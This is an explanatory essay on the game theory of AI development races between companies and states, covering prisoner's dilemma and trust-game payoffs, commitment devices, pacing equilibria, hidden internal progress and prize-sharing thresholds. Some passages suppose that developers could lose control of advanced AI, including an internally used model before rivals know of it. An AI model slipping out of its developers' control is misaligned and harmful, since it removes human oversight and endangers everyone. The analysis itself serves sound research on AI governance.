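# Commitment devices and cooperative mechanisms for slowing AI races

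## What makes AI development a race, and what could change it?

In an AI race, developers compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, and each works faster than it would if it could count on its rivals to slow down too. Economists and scholars of international relations have proposed many arrangements to change this, such as treaties with inspectors, promises to share the winner's profits, pledges to pause if others pause, licences and joint projects. All are meant to produce restraint, which means developing AI capability more slowly than one could, or pausing its development entirely.

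Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the few companies competing to build the leading AI systems. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They turned to the government because, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

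The United States and China account for most of this work, and many Americans describe the two countries as being in a race too. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in such a race: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI they build. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the human level. If they are right, the race between the two countries is driven partly by what the US government expects China to do.

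### Two developers, four payoffs

In the simplest model, two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or advance, without seeing the other's choice. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, applies this model to two countries considering a pause, and it fits two companies equally well. The table below gives Gan's payoffs, with A's first in each box.

| | B holds back | B advances |
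|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A developer's payoff is C = 2.5 when both developers hold back, T = 3.2 when it alone advances, R = 1.0 when both race, and S = 0.6 when it alone holds back. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of cooperating, but here it always stands for racing.) Gan computes these unitless payoffs from assumed values for survival, control and cost, and offers them as an illustration.

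If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by holding back and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing. A does better by advancing in both cases, and because the table is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would have got 2.5 each if both had held back.

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual advance is an equilibrium because a developer that switched to holding back would drop from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not, because either developer could rise from 2.5 to 3.2 by advancing. The two outcomes in which only one developer advances are not equilibria either, because the other would gain by advancing too. Mutual advance is therefore the only equilibrium in the table, even though both developers would do better under mutual restraint.

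A game with this order of payoffs, T > C > R > S, is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should advance. Reassurance therefore achieves nothing, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 0.7 by advancing.

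### The trust game

Now let T fall from 3.2 to 2.2 and leave the other numbers alone.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.2 |
| **A advances** | 2.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If its rival holds back, each party now does better by holding back too (2.5 rather than 2.2), but if its rival advances, it still does better by advancing (1.0 rather than 0.6). This game has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual advance, and both parties prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call it a trust game, an assurance game or a stag hunt. The last name comes from the example of two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone.

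Developers in a trust game don't automatically hold back. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then gives A an average payoff of 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), and advancing gives 2.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent. A developer that sees a 50 percent chance of its rival holding back will race (1.6 against 1.55), even though it would rather both held back. A mistaken belief about the rival is enough to start a race, so it matters whether Rendall and colleagues read China correctly.

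In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. They reason that a state would race only if it expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that this same assumption makes winning dangerous. A rival that sees such an advantage coming may attack first. A system able to overpower the world's militaries would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The few people who commanded it could also overthrow their own government. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

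They also show how fear can override such a preference. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, although it would have abstained had it trusted China to abstain too.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie give a rule for telling the two games apart. In their model, two powers each get 1 if both comply with an agreement. Winning a race is worth *W*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the power that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *p*. Breaking the agreement is then worth *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* on average, and the powers are in a trust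 game as long as this is below 1. With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, which Aarne and Petrie find reasonable, a power should comply unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 percent. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent.

The disagreement is over how much a government or company would value winning relative to the risk that nobody survives. No measurement settles this, and Gan says that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and control. It seems prudent to design for the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to cheat is larger, rather than count on a trust game.

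### Commitment devices

A rival has little reason to believe a developer that merely announces restraint. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes a promise believable by removing a later option or making it less attractive. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the idea, and the Nobel Prize committee (2005) illustrated it with a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. The army gains from having fewer options because the enemy can see that it will not retreat.

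An AI developer might commit to holding back by putting up money. If developer A gives a third party a deposit worth 1.0 that it loses by advancing, its payoffs from advancing drop from 3.2 and 1.0 to 2.2 and 0.0, so A will hold back whatever developer B does. In a trust game, B then holds back too, which is the result Katzke and Futerman expect from such a device. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same deposit hurts A, because B advances and gets 3.2 while A gets 0.6.

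A better deposit is one that a developer loses only if it advances while the other holds back. If both developers post it, T falls from 3.2 to 2.2 and R stays at 1.0, which changes the first table into the second.

### Four ways to change the game

Deposits, fines and shared profits all work by changing the payoffs of winning or losing. With Gan's numbers, such a mechanism must reduce a lone racer's payoff by more than 0.7 before mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Compensating the developer left behind is not enough. If that developer's payoff (S) rose from 0.6 to 1.2 while the lone racer's payoff (T) stayed at 3.2, each developer would hold back if its rival raced and race if its rival held back. This is a game of chicken, in which mutual restraint is not an equilibrium.

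Other mechanisms change what each side can see of the other's actions. Any agreement carries the risk of a breakout, in which one party secretly advances while the other keeps its word. Inspection can give the honest party time to respond, so the cheater sometimes gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. In a trust game, better information may be enough to stop the race, because a party that is confident enough of its rival's restraint will also hold back.

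A third approach makes each party's choice depend on the other's. Katzke and Futerman describe a conditional commitment, in which A binds itself to hold back if B does. B can then no longer get 3.2 by racing while A holds back, so it gets 2.5 if it holds back and 1.0 if it races. The pledge must be binding, because in a prisoner's dilemma A would gain by breaking it once B has held back. Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that if the parties move in turn, only one needs to be able to commit itself, because the other can go first, but if they must move simultaneously, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

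The last approach removes a choice. Schelling gives the example of two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes, and may have to make the island useless to do it. Aarne and Petrie study a technical counterpart, a guarantee processor built into AI chips that would block computations the parties had agreed to ban. If neither side can advance, only the box with 2.5 remains. But a state that found a way around the processor could advance while its rivals' chips still blocked the banned computations, and its lead might be larger than under an agreement that relied on inspection alone.

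### Joining and complying

An agreement must meet two conditions, and it can meet either one without the other. Each party must want to join, which means it expects to do better with the agreement than without one. Each must then want to comply, which means it expects to do better by keeping the terms than by breaking them while the other party keeps them.

In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, each country gets 2.5 if both show restraint and 1.0 in an open race, so both have reason to promise restraint. But a bare promise doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because a country that cheats while the other complies gets 3.2. If thorough inspection deterred all cheating but lowered each country's payoff by more than 1.5, neither would sign, because the agreement would be worth less to them than racing. A developer that is well ahead also has less reason to join, as Aarne and Petrie note, because it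 already has a high chance of winning without an agreement. The party behind may have to offer concessions.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, had problems with both participation and compliance. The United States never joined. Canada joined with a target of 6 percent below its 1990 emissions, but its 2005 emissions were 30 percent above that target. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that a treaty must also demand something substantial. Nearly every country joined the earlier Framework Convention on Climate Change, and all of them complied with it, but it did not require them to cut emissions.

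### Who enforces

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a violation. Outside enforcement means punishment or compulsion by a third party, such as a court or regulator. Self-enforcement can be fragile. In Gan's model, inspection can make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too, so two countries that each expect the other to cheat will still race.

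Courts can hold companies to their agreements. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right is valuable because it gives the corporation the power to make a promise. A lender or a partner will deal with a company because it can take the company to court. Schelling names some limits to this power that could matter for AI firms. Courts may refuse to enforce certain agreements between competitors, such as agreements on prices, and a firm without the assets to pay damages has little to fear from losing a lawsuit.

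States have no such authority above them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats the lack of third-party enforcement as the defining feature of environmental treaties, whose terms therefore have to make it worth each country's while to stay in and comply. Some treaties achieve this. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and panels of the World Trade Organization ruled that these broke its rules. The organisation could not compel the United States to lift the tariffs, but it could permit the European Union to retaliate. The EU drew up tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, to begin in December 2003, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date. The threat that made the outside ruling effective came from another member of the treaty, which had its own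 reasons to carry it out.

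## When do rivals slow down with nobody to enforce it?

Even without a treaty or a panel to rule on their conduct, two AI companies can each threaten to race if the other does. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Later that year, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about their own profits would slow down without any enforcement.

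### Capability against safety

In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparation, advances at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the capability of the leader, the more capable firm, is at or below the level of safety. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. The laggard's capability doesn't affect it.

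Each unit of progress raises a firm's profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*. The firms can avoid all danger by pacing, which here means developing at exactly speed *g*, so that capability never overtakes safety.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at rate 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Discounted at rate 3, these profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each firm per unit of initial profit. If both race, their profits grow at rate 1, but they may lose everything. A constant hazard *h* of that loss works like extra discounting, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + *h*), or 1/(2 + *h*).

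If the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing forever the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

### The two cutoffs

Their main theorem compares the effective hazard with a lower cutoff of (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 with these numbers, and an upper cutoff of (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.0. The table applies the theorem to four hazards.

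| Effective hazard | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | Pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, each firm does better if both race than if both pace. A firm can also guarantee itself at least the payoff from both racing by racing itself, because if its rival goes slower, it faces the same danger as when both race and earns at least as much. The firms therefore cannot sustain permanent pacing.

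The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. Slowing from speed 1 to speed *g* avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. The leader keeps racing if the hazard is below 1.0. Above that, it would rather slow down for a while, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

When both firms slow down, each also avoids some of the damage its rival's progress would have done. The cutoffs differ by this amount, (1 − *g*)β. Between the cutoffs, a firm benefits from slowing down only if its rival does too.

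Fudenberg and Koh give an example at an effective hazard of 0.9, where the leader and safety are both at 0.20 and the laggard is at 0.10. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit. If it paces until the laggard catches up and the laggard then keeps racing, the leader has to race again. It then gets 0.3396, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

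If the laggard had also slowed down once it caught up, the same slowdown would have been worth about 0.370 to the leader, according to the paper's formula. The leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the laggard will join it, because it loses 0.005 if the laggard doesn't and gains 0.025 if the laggard does.

The hazards in these examples are high. The model doesn't specify a unit of time, but if one unit is ten years, profits grow at about 10 percent a year when both firms race and 5 percent when both pace. The firms will then pace only if racing carries a hazard of at least 5 percent a year. In general, firms will pace only if the yearly hazard is at least as large as the yearly profit growth they give up. Companies whose profits could double every year would pace only if they expected disaster very soon. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier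 to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

They also show that a higher hazard, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour pacing. The claim about hazard is open to dispute. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating even though both acknowledge that a catastrophe is possible.

### The threat to race again

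Two firms can keep each other pacing if each paces until either one races, and then races forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that it sustains permanent pacing if each firm prefers pacing forever to racing forever at every level of capability it would pass through. If either firm lacks this preference at any of those levels, no threat can sustain permanent pacing.

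The threat must also be credible, meaning that a firm would want to carry it out. Once its rival has started to race, each unit of progress the firm gives up reduces its profit at rate α = 2. The most it can save by holding back is the highest possible hazard divided by (1 − *g*). At a constant hazard of 0.75 this is 1.5, so the firm prefers to race and its threat is credible. At a hazard of 1.1 it is 2.2, more than the 2 it loses, and the proof no longer works. But pacing doesn't need the threat in that case, because the danger alone is enough to slow a leader down.

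The grim trigger's weakness is that both firms would regret using it. At a hazard of 0.75, racing forever gives each firm a payoff of 0.364, while returning to pacing would give each 0.400. They would therefore have good reason to forgive a violation, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. The strategies in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem don't punish past conduct. A firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. These strategies sustain pacing at the same hazards if the firms can see each other's progress.

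Threats can also support unsafe agreements. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which two firms take turns racing above the level of safety while the other waits. If the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, both firms earn more this way than by pacing. The numbers used here do not meet that condition, but the example shows that two companies could cooperate well and still put everyone else at risk.

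All of this assumes that the firms' capabilities start level with safety. If capabilities are already ahead, pacing must begin with a pause while safety catches up, and the existing capabilities remain dangerous during that pause. Fudenberg and Koh show that evenly matched firms will wait only if safety is close enough behind. With a constant hazard of 0.75, their formulas imply a maximum wait of about 0.085 units of time, or ten months if a unit is ten years. At a hazard of 0.9, the maximum is about 0.12 units, or fifteen months. If the wait would be longer, each firm earns more when both race than when both pause, so they would not agree to a pause even if a court could enforce one.

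### How long can progress stay hidden?

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag *L*. It becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it at the end of the lag.

A firm can now break out by racing in secret. When the other firm notices, after *L* units of time, the hidden lead is (1 − *g*)*L*. The other firm then races too but can never close the gap, so a longer lag makes the lead larger and a breakout more valuable.

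The next table gives the four payoffs for a short lag and a long one, both at a constant hazard of 0.75. These figures are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formula and are not reported by them.

| Lag | Breaks out alone (T) | Both pace (C) | Both race (R) | Paces while the rival breaks out (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.282 |

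With a lag of 0.1, C is larger than T, and the firms are in a trust game. Raising the lag to 0.5 makes T larger than C and turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger and the profits are the same in both rows.

The longest lag at which pacing survives, *L*\*, is the one that makes a breakout worth exactly as much as pacing. With a constant hazard *h* and the numbers above, the payoff from a breakout is

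(1 − *E*)/(1.5 + *h*) + *E*/(2 + *h*), where *E* = e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*).

Setting this equal to 0.4 and solving for the lag gives

*L*\* = −ln[0.8(1 − *h*)(2 + *h*)]/(1.5 + *h*).

The longest lag the firms could tolerate is about 0.27 units of time at a hazard of 0.75 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. These figures are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula, and their paper does not report them. If a unit of time is ten years, the tolerable lags are 2.7 and 6.1 years. If it is one year, which would mean that racing firms multiply their profits by 2.7 every year, the lags are only about three and seven months.

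When the hazard is at the lower cutoff of 0.5, *L*\* is zero, so any secrecy destroys pacing. *L*\* grows without limit as the hazard approaches the upper cutoff of 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can survive a lag of any length at or above that cutoff, because a firm would not want to race ahead of safety even if nobody ever found out.

A firm that wants its rival to keep pacing therefore has a reason to reveal its internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it could let an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follow its internal research. This would shorten the lag without requiring the firm to release anything.

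This treatment of hidden models is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that a model poses no danger until the company deploys it. A company that uses a model for its own research could lose control of it before any rival knew it existed. Such a model might also speed up that research, making the company's hidden lead grow faster than (1 − *g*)*L* and the tolerable lag shorter than the formula implies.

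### A simpler model with a finish line

Fudenberg and Koh's race never ends and has no winner. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study a race with a single winner. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one, at which they put less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

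Two countries that go at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with a probability *x* that is below one half. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(A − B).

Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone wins a quarter of the time. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Winning is worth 8 more than losing, so this increase is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. Restraint is therefore stable if the downside of accelerating is greater than 2. The downside does not have to exceed the full 8, because accelerating adds only 25 percentage points to the country's chance of winning.

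No loss *c* is large enough to rule out mutual racing, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. Once one country accelerates, both suffer *c* whatever the other does, so a country that holds back only reduces its own chance of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can reduce the danger by itself, because the danger depends on how far ahead of safety the leader is. If two firms are exactly level and one slows down, the other becomes the leader and the danger stays the same. The theorem rules out racing at high hazards because it requires each firm's plan to be its best choice from every position, including those in which it leads. Their version with a lag requires only that neither firm could gain by changing its whole plan at the start, and mutual racing then remains an equilibrium at every hazard.

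Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them succeeds, and they too use the threat to race forever after a violation. Suppose that *c* is only 1, so that a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In every round without a winner, let each country earn 1 if both hold back and 0.9 if both accelerate, and let a country that accelerates alone earn 1.2. If the chance of a winner in each round is 10 percent, a country expects 15 from keeping the agreement and about 13.6 from breaking it. If the chance is 90 percent, it expects 6.1 from keeping it and 6.9 from breaking it. (The formula is theirs, but the numbers are only an illustration.)

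The threat of future racing therefore deters cheating less as the end of the race approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish a cheater. With these numbers, the agreement fails once the chance that someone wins exceeds about 48 percent per round. Fudenberg and Koh's results don't account for this problem, because a firm that races ahead in their model never gains a lead large enough to make its rival's response irrelevant. If AI could give its owner such a lead, their results overstate how well threats work late in a race.

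### More firms and slower safety research

Both models have only two players, but several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as their number does not itself change the industry's total hazard. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down, the others do not, because they still gain as much from speeding up.

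A grim trigger is more fragile with more firms, because a single departure starts a race among all of them. If each firm has an independent 5 percent chance of departing in a given year, the chance of avoiding a race that year is 90 percent with two firms and 77 percent with five.

Fudenberg and Koh also take the speed of safety progress, *g*, as given, although their results depend heavily on it. At a constant hazard of 0.75 and *g* = 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria. If *g* rises to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and only pacing remains. If *g* falls to 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and only racing remains. A government could therefore make restraint more likely by funding safety research, without regulating any developer.

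The firms themselves have less reason to pay for this research. Safety methods that anyone can use also protect a firm's rival, so each would prefer that the other pay. Slowing down might also reduce *g*. If safety researchers learn mostly from studying the newest models, they will learn less when new models arrive less often, and pacing will lose some of its benefit.

### Choosing between two equilibria

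Between the two cutoffs, the theory does not predict whether the firms will pace or race, because that depends on what each expects the other to do. Public statements can change these expectations. In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

A company's statement that it favours pacing is weak evidence of what it intends. A firm that plans to race also gains if its rival slows down, so it has the same reason to say this. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's development, both to show that they are cooperating and to notice when a rival is not.

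Stopping can convince a rival more than a promise to stop. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, and that technology it has already built carries no further risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes beyond the level of capability at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. Either firm can stop at that level, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. The argument works for any number of firms.

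Making the stop permanent acts as a commitment device and removes the equilibrium in which everyone races forever. A real AI company would struggle to make such a commitment, since it could rehire its researchers and rent new computers. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can resume at any time, which is more realistic, and a firm that slows down cannot be sure its rival will follow.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other. In each round, players chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves earned more right away but raised a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found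 no significant difference.

Players in the experiment were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, or if they were behind. Those who started with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later. People do seem to retaliate, as they must for the threat to race again to work, but one early unsafe move may also lead to a lasting race. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. Each player also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would act if one player's choice could ruin both.

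A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt to *Racing to Ruin* by assuming that some firms will race no matter what, and that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

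In one numerical example, a firm that sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational might still stop at an agreed date if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is shorter than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Faster news can rule out stopping only when the firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 12 percent.

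## Does sharing the prize slow the race?

Developers would have less reason to hurry if they stood to gain less by winning or lose less by losing. In Gan's model of competing labs, the contest for the prize accounts for about 91 percent of the extra risk that labs create by racing instead of coordinating. The winner could weaken this contest by paying part of its gains to the loser. It could also pay people outside the race, for example under a windfall clause, a company's advance commitment to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. The two kinds of payment have quite different effects.

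### Deploying to forestall a rival

Tan models two developers that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) at any moment. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the rival gets a share *f* and the first developer keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each developer *D*. Their average payoffs are:

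First to deploy: (1 − *f*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Rival: *f*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines because it hits both developers equally, whoever caused it. A developer that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't will compare these two payoffs, and the loss cancels out. Going first is better once (1 − 2*f*)π*V* exceeds *I*, which means once *V* exceeds

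*I* / ((1 − 2*f*)π).

This is the preemption threshold, the value at which developers deploy to keep a rival from deploying first. It doesn't depend on *D*, so a worse catastrophe would not delay deployment.

A developer with no rival to forestall would compare deploying with doing nothing, which pays zero. It would deploy only if *V* exceeded

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *f*)π).

Tan calls this the survival threshold. If the preemption threshold is lower, a developer deploys at values between the two even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

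Suppose that *I* = 1, π = 0.8 and *D* = 10, so that each developer's expected loss from a catastrophe is 2. If the winner takes everything, the preemption threshold is 1.25 and the survival threshold is 3.75. When the prize is worth 2, a developer deploys because it gets −1.4 by deploying first and −2 by letting its rival deploy first.

In Tan's model, the value of AGI tends to grow over time, and π rises with the time spent on safety research. A higher preemption threshold is useful because it delays deployment, which leaves more time for that research.

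Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap under different conditions. Firms in their model race at an expected loss once the market for AGI exceeds a critical size, whereas in Tan's model a sufficiently valuable prize makes deployment worth its risk. A larger prize therefore makes racing less reasonable in their model and more reasonable in Tan's, but in both models firms may race for something they would be better off without.

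### How much the winner would have to share

The next table shows how the two thresholds change as the loser's share rises.

| Loser's share (*f*) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| 0.3 | 3.13 | 5.36 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

When the loser gets 40 percent of the prize, the gap between the thresholds closes. Smaller shares delay deployment but do little to narrow the gap, which is slightly wider at 20 percent than at zero.

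The gap exists whenever the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold. Multiplying out that inequality gives *fI* < (1 − 2*f*)(1 − π)*D*, so there is a gap if

*D* > *fI* / ((1 − 2*f*)(1 − π)).

Tan's paper gives a different rearrangement, which cannot be right because it contains *V*, and *V* appears in neither threshold. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives the condition given here. If the loser gets nothing, any possible catastrophe, however small, creates a gap.

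Solving for *f* gives the share that closes the gap:

*f*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

With the numbers above, the required share is 2/5, or 40 percent. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, it would be about 49 percent. It never has to exceed one half, because an even split gives the winner and the loser the same amount of the prize.

Tan derives the same formula by finding when the preemption threshold reaches the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two developers jointly. That value is (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)/π, or 6.25 in this example. The factor of 2 appears because deployment exposes both developers to the catastrophe. The two calculations agree because both developers get zero at that value and a 40 percent share.

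Tan favours sharing somewhat more than this as a precaution, since nobody knows *D* or π. At a share of 45 percent the preemption threshold rises to 12.5, but this may overstate the extra protection. Suppose AGI is worth 8. A developer then gets 0.52 by deploying and 0.88 if its rival deploys instead, so each would rather let the other go first and bear the cost. But if a developer expected its rival to wait forever, it would deploy, because 0.52 is better than nothing.

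### What if neither developer deploys?

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This conclusion assumes that someone will deploy. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, in which the prospect of destruction kept both sides from attacking. Tan's paper gives a formula for the value at which a state would strike first in a nuclear standoff. With the numbers used here, that value is 3.75, three times the preemption threshold for AGI. The only difference between the two cases is that a state that holds back in a nuclear standoff keeps the peace and gets zero, while a developer that holds back in the AGI race still faces its rival's catastrophe and gets −2.

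If both AI developers held back, they too would get zero. The table below adds this possibility to Tan's model of a winner-takes-all race, assuming that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. Tan does not report these payoffs, but they follow from the formulas above.

| Value of AGI | Both hold back (C) | Deploys alone (T) | Both try to deploy (R) | Rival deploys alone (S) | Game |
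|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2 | Trust game |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.7 | −2 | Both prefer a race to a pause |

In the suicide region, from 1.25 to 3.75, the danger of catastrophe puts the developers in a trust game. A pause could therefore work there without any payment if each developer has good enough information about its rival.

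At values between 3.75 and 6.25, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance no longer helps. Sharing the prize helps most in this range. If the loser gets 40 percent of the prize, a developer does better by holding back at any value below 6.25, whatever its rival does.

### Paying outsiders instead of the rival

Now suppose the winner gives a share *w* of the prize to people outside the race, and the rival gets nothing. The first to deploy gets (1 − *w*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the rival gets −(1 − π)*D*. Working out the thresholds again gives:

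Preemption threshold: *I* / ((1 − *w*)π)

Survival threshold: (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *w*)π)

Tan does not consider this case. The donation multiplies both thresholds by 1/(1 − *w*). If the winner donates 40 percent, the preemption threshold rises to 2.08 and the survival threshold to 6.25. If it donates 80 percent, they rise to 6.25 and 18.75. Donations therefore delay deployment, but they never close the gap between the thresholds, because the survival threshold in this example is always three times the preemption threshold.

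A developer would have to donate 80 percent of the prize to outsiders to get the same delay it would get by paying its rival 40 percent. Paying the rival is twice as effective because it makes winning less attractive and losing more attractive, while a donation only makes winning less attractive. Tan suggests using a windfall clause to pay the rival, but O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the clause in 2020, wanted the money to go to good causes, which would not have the effect Tan calculates.

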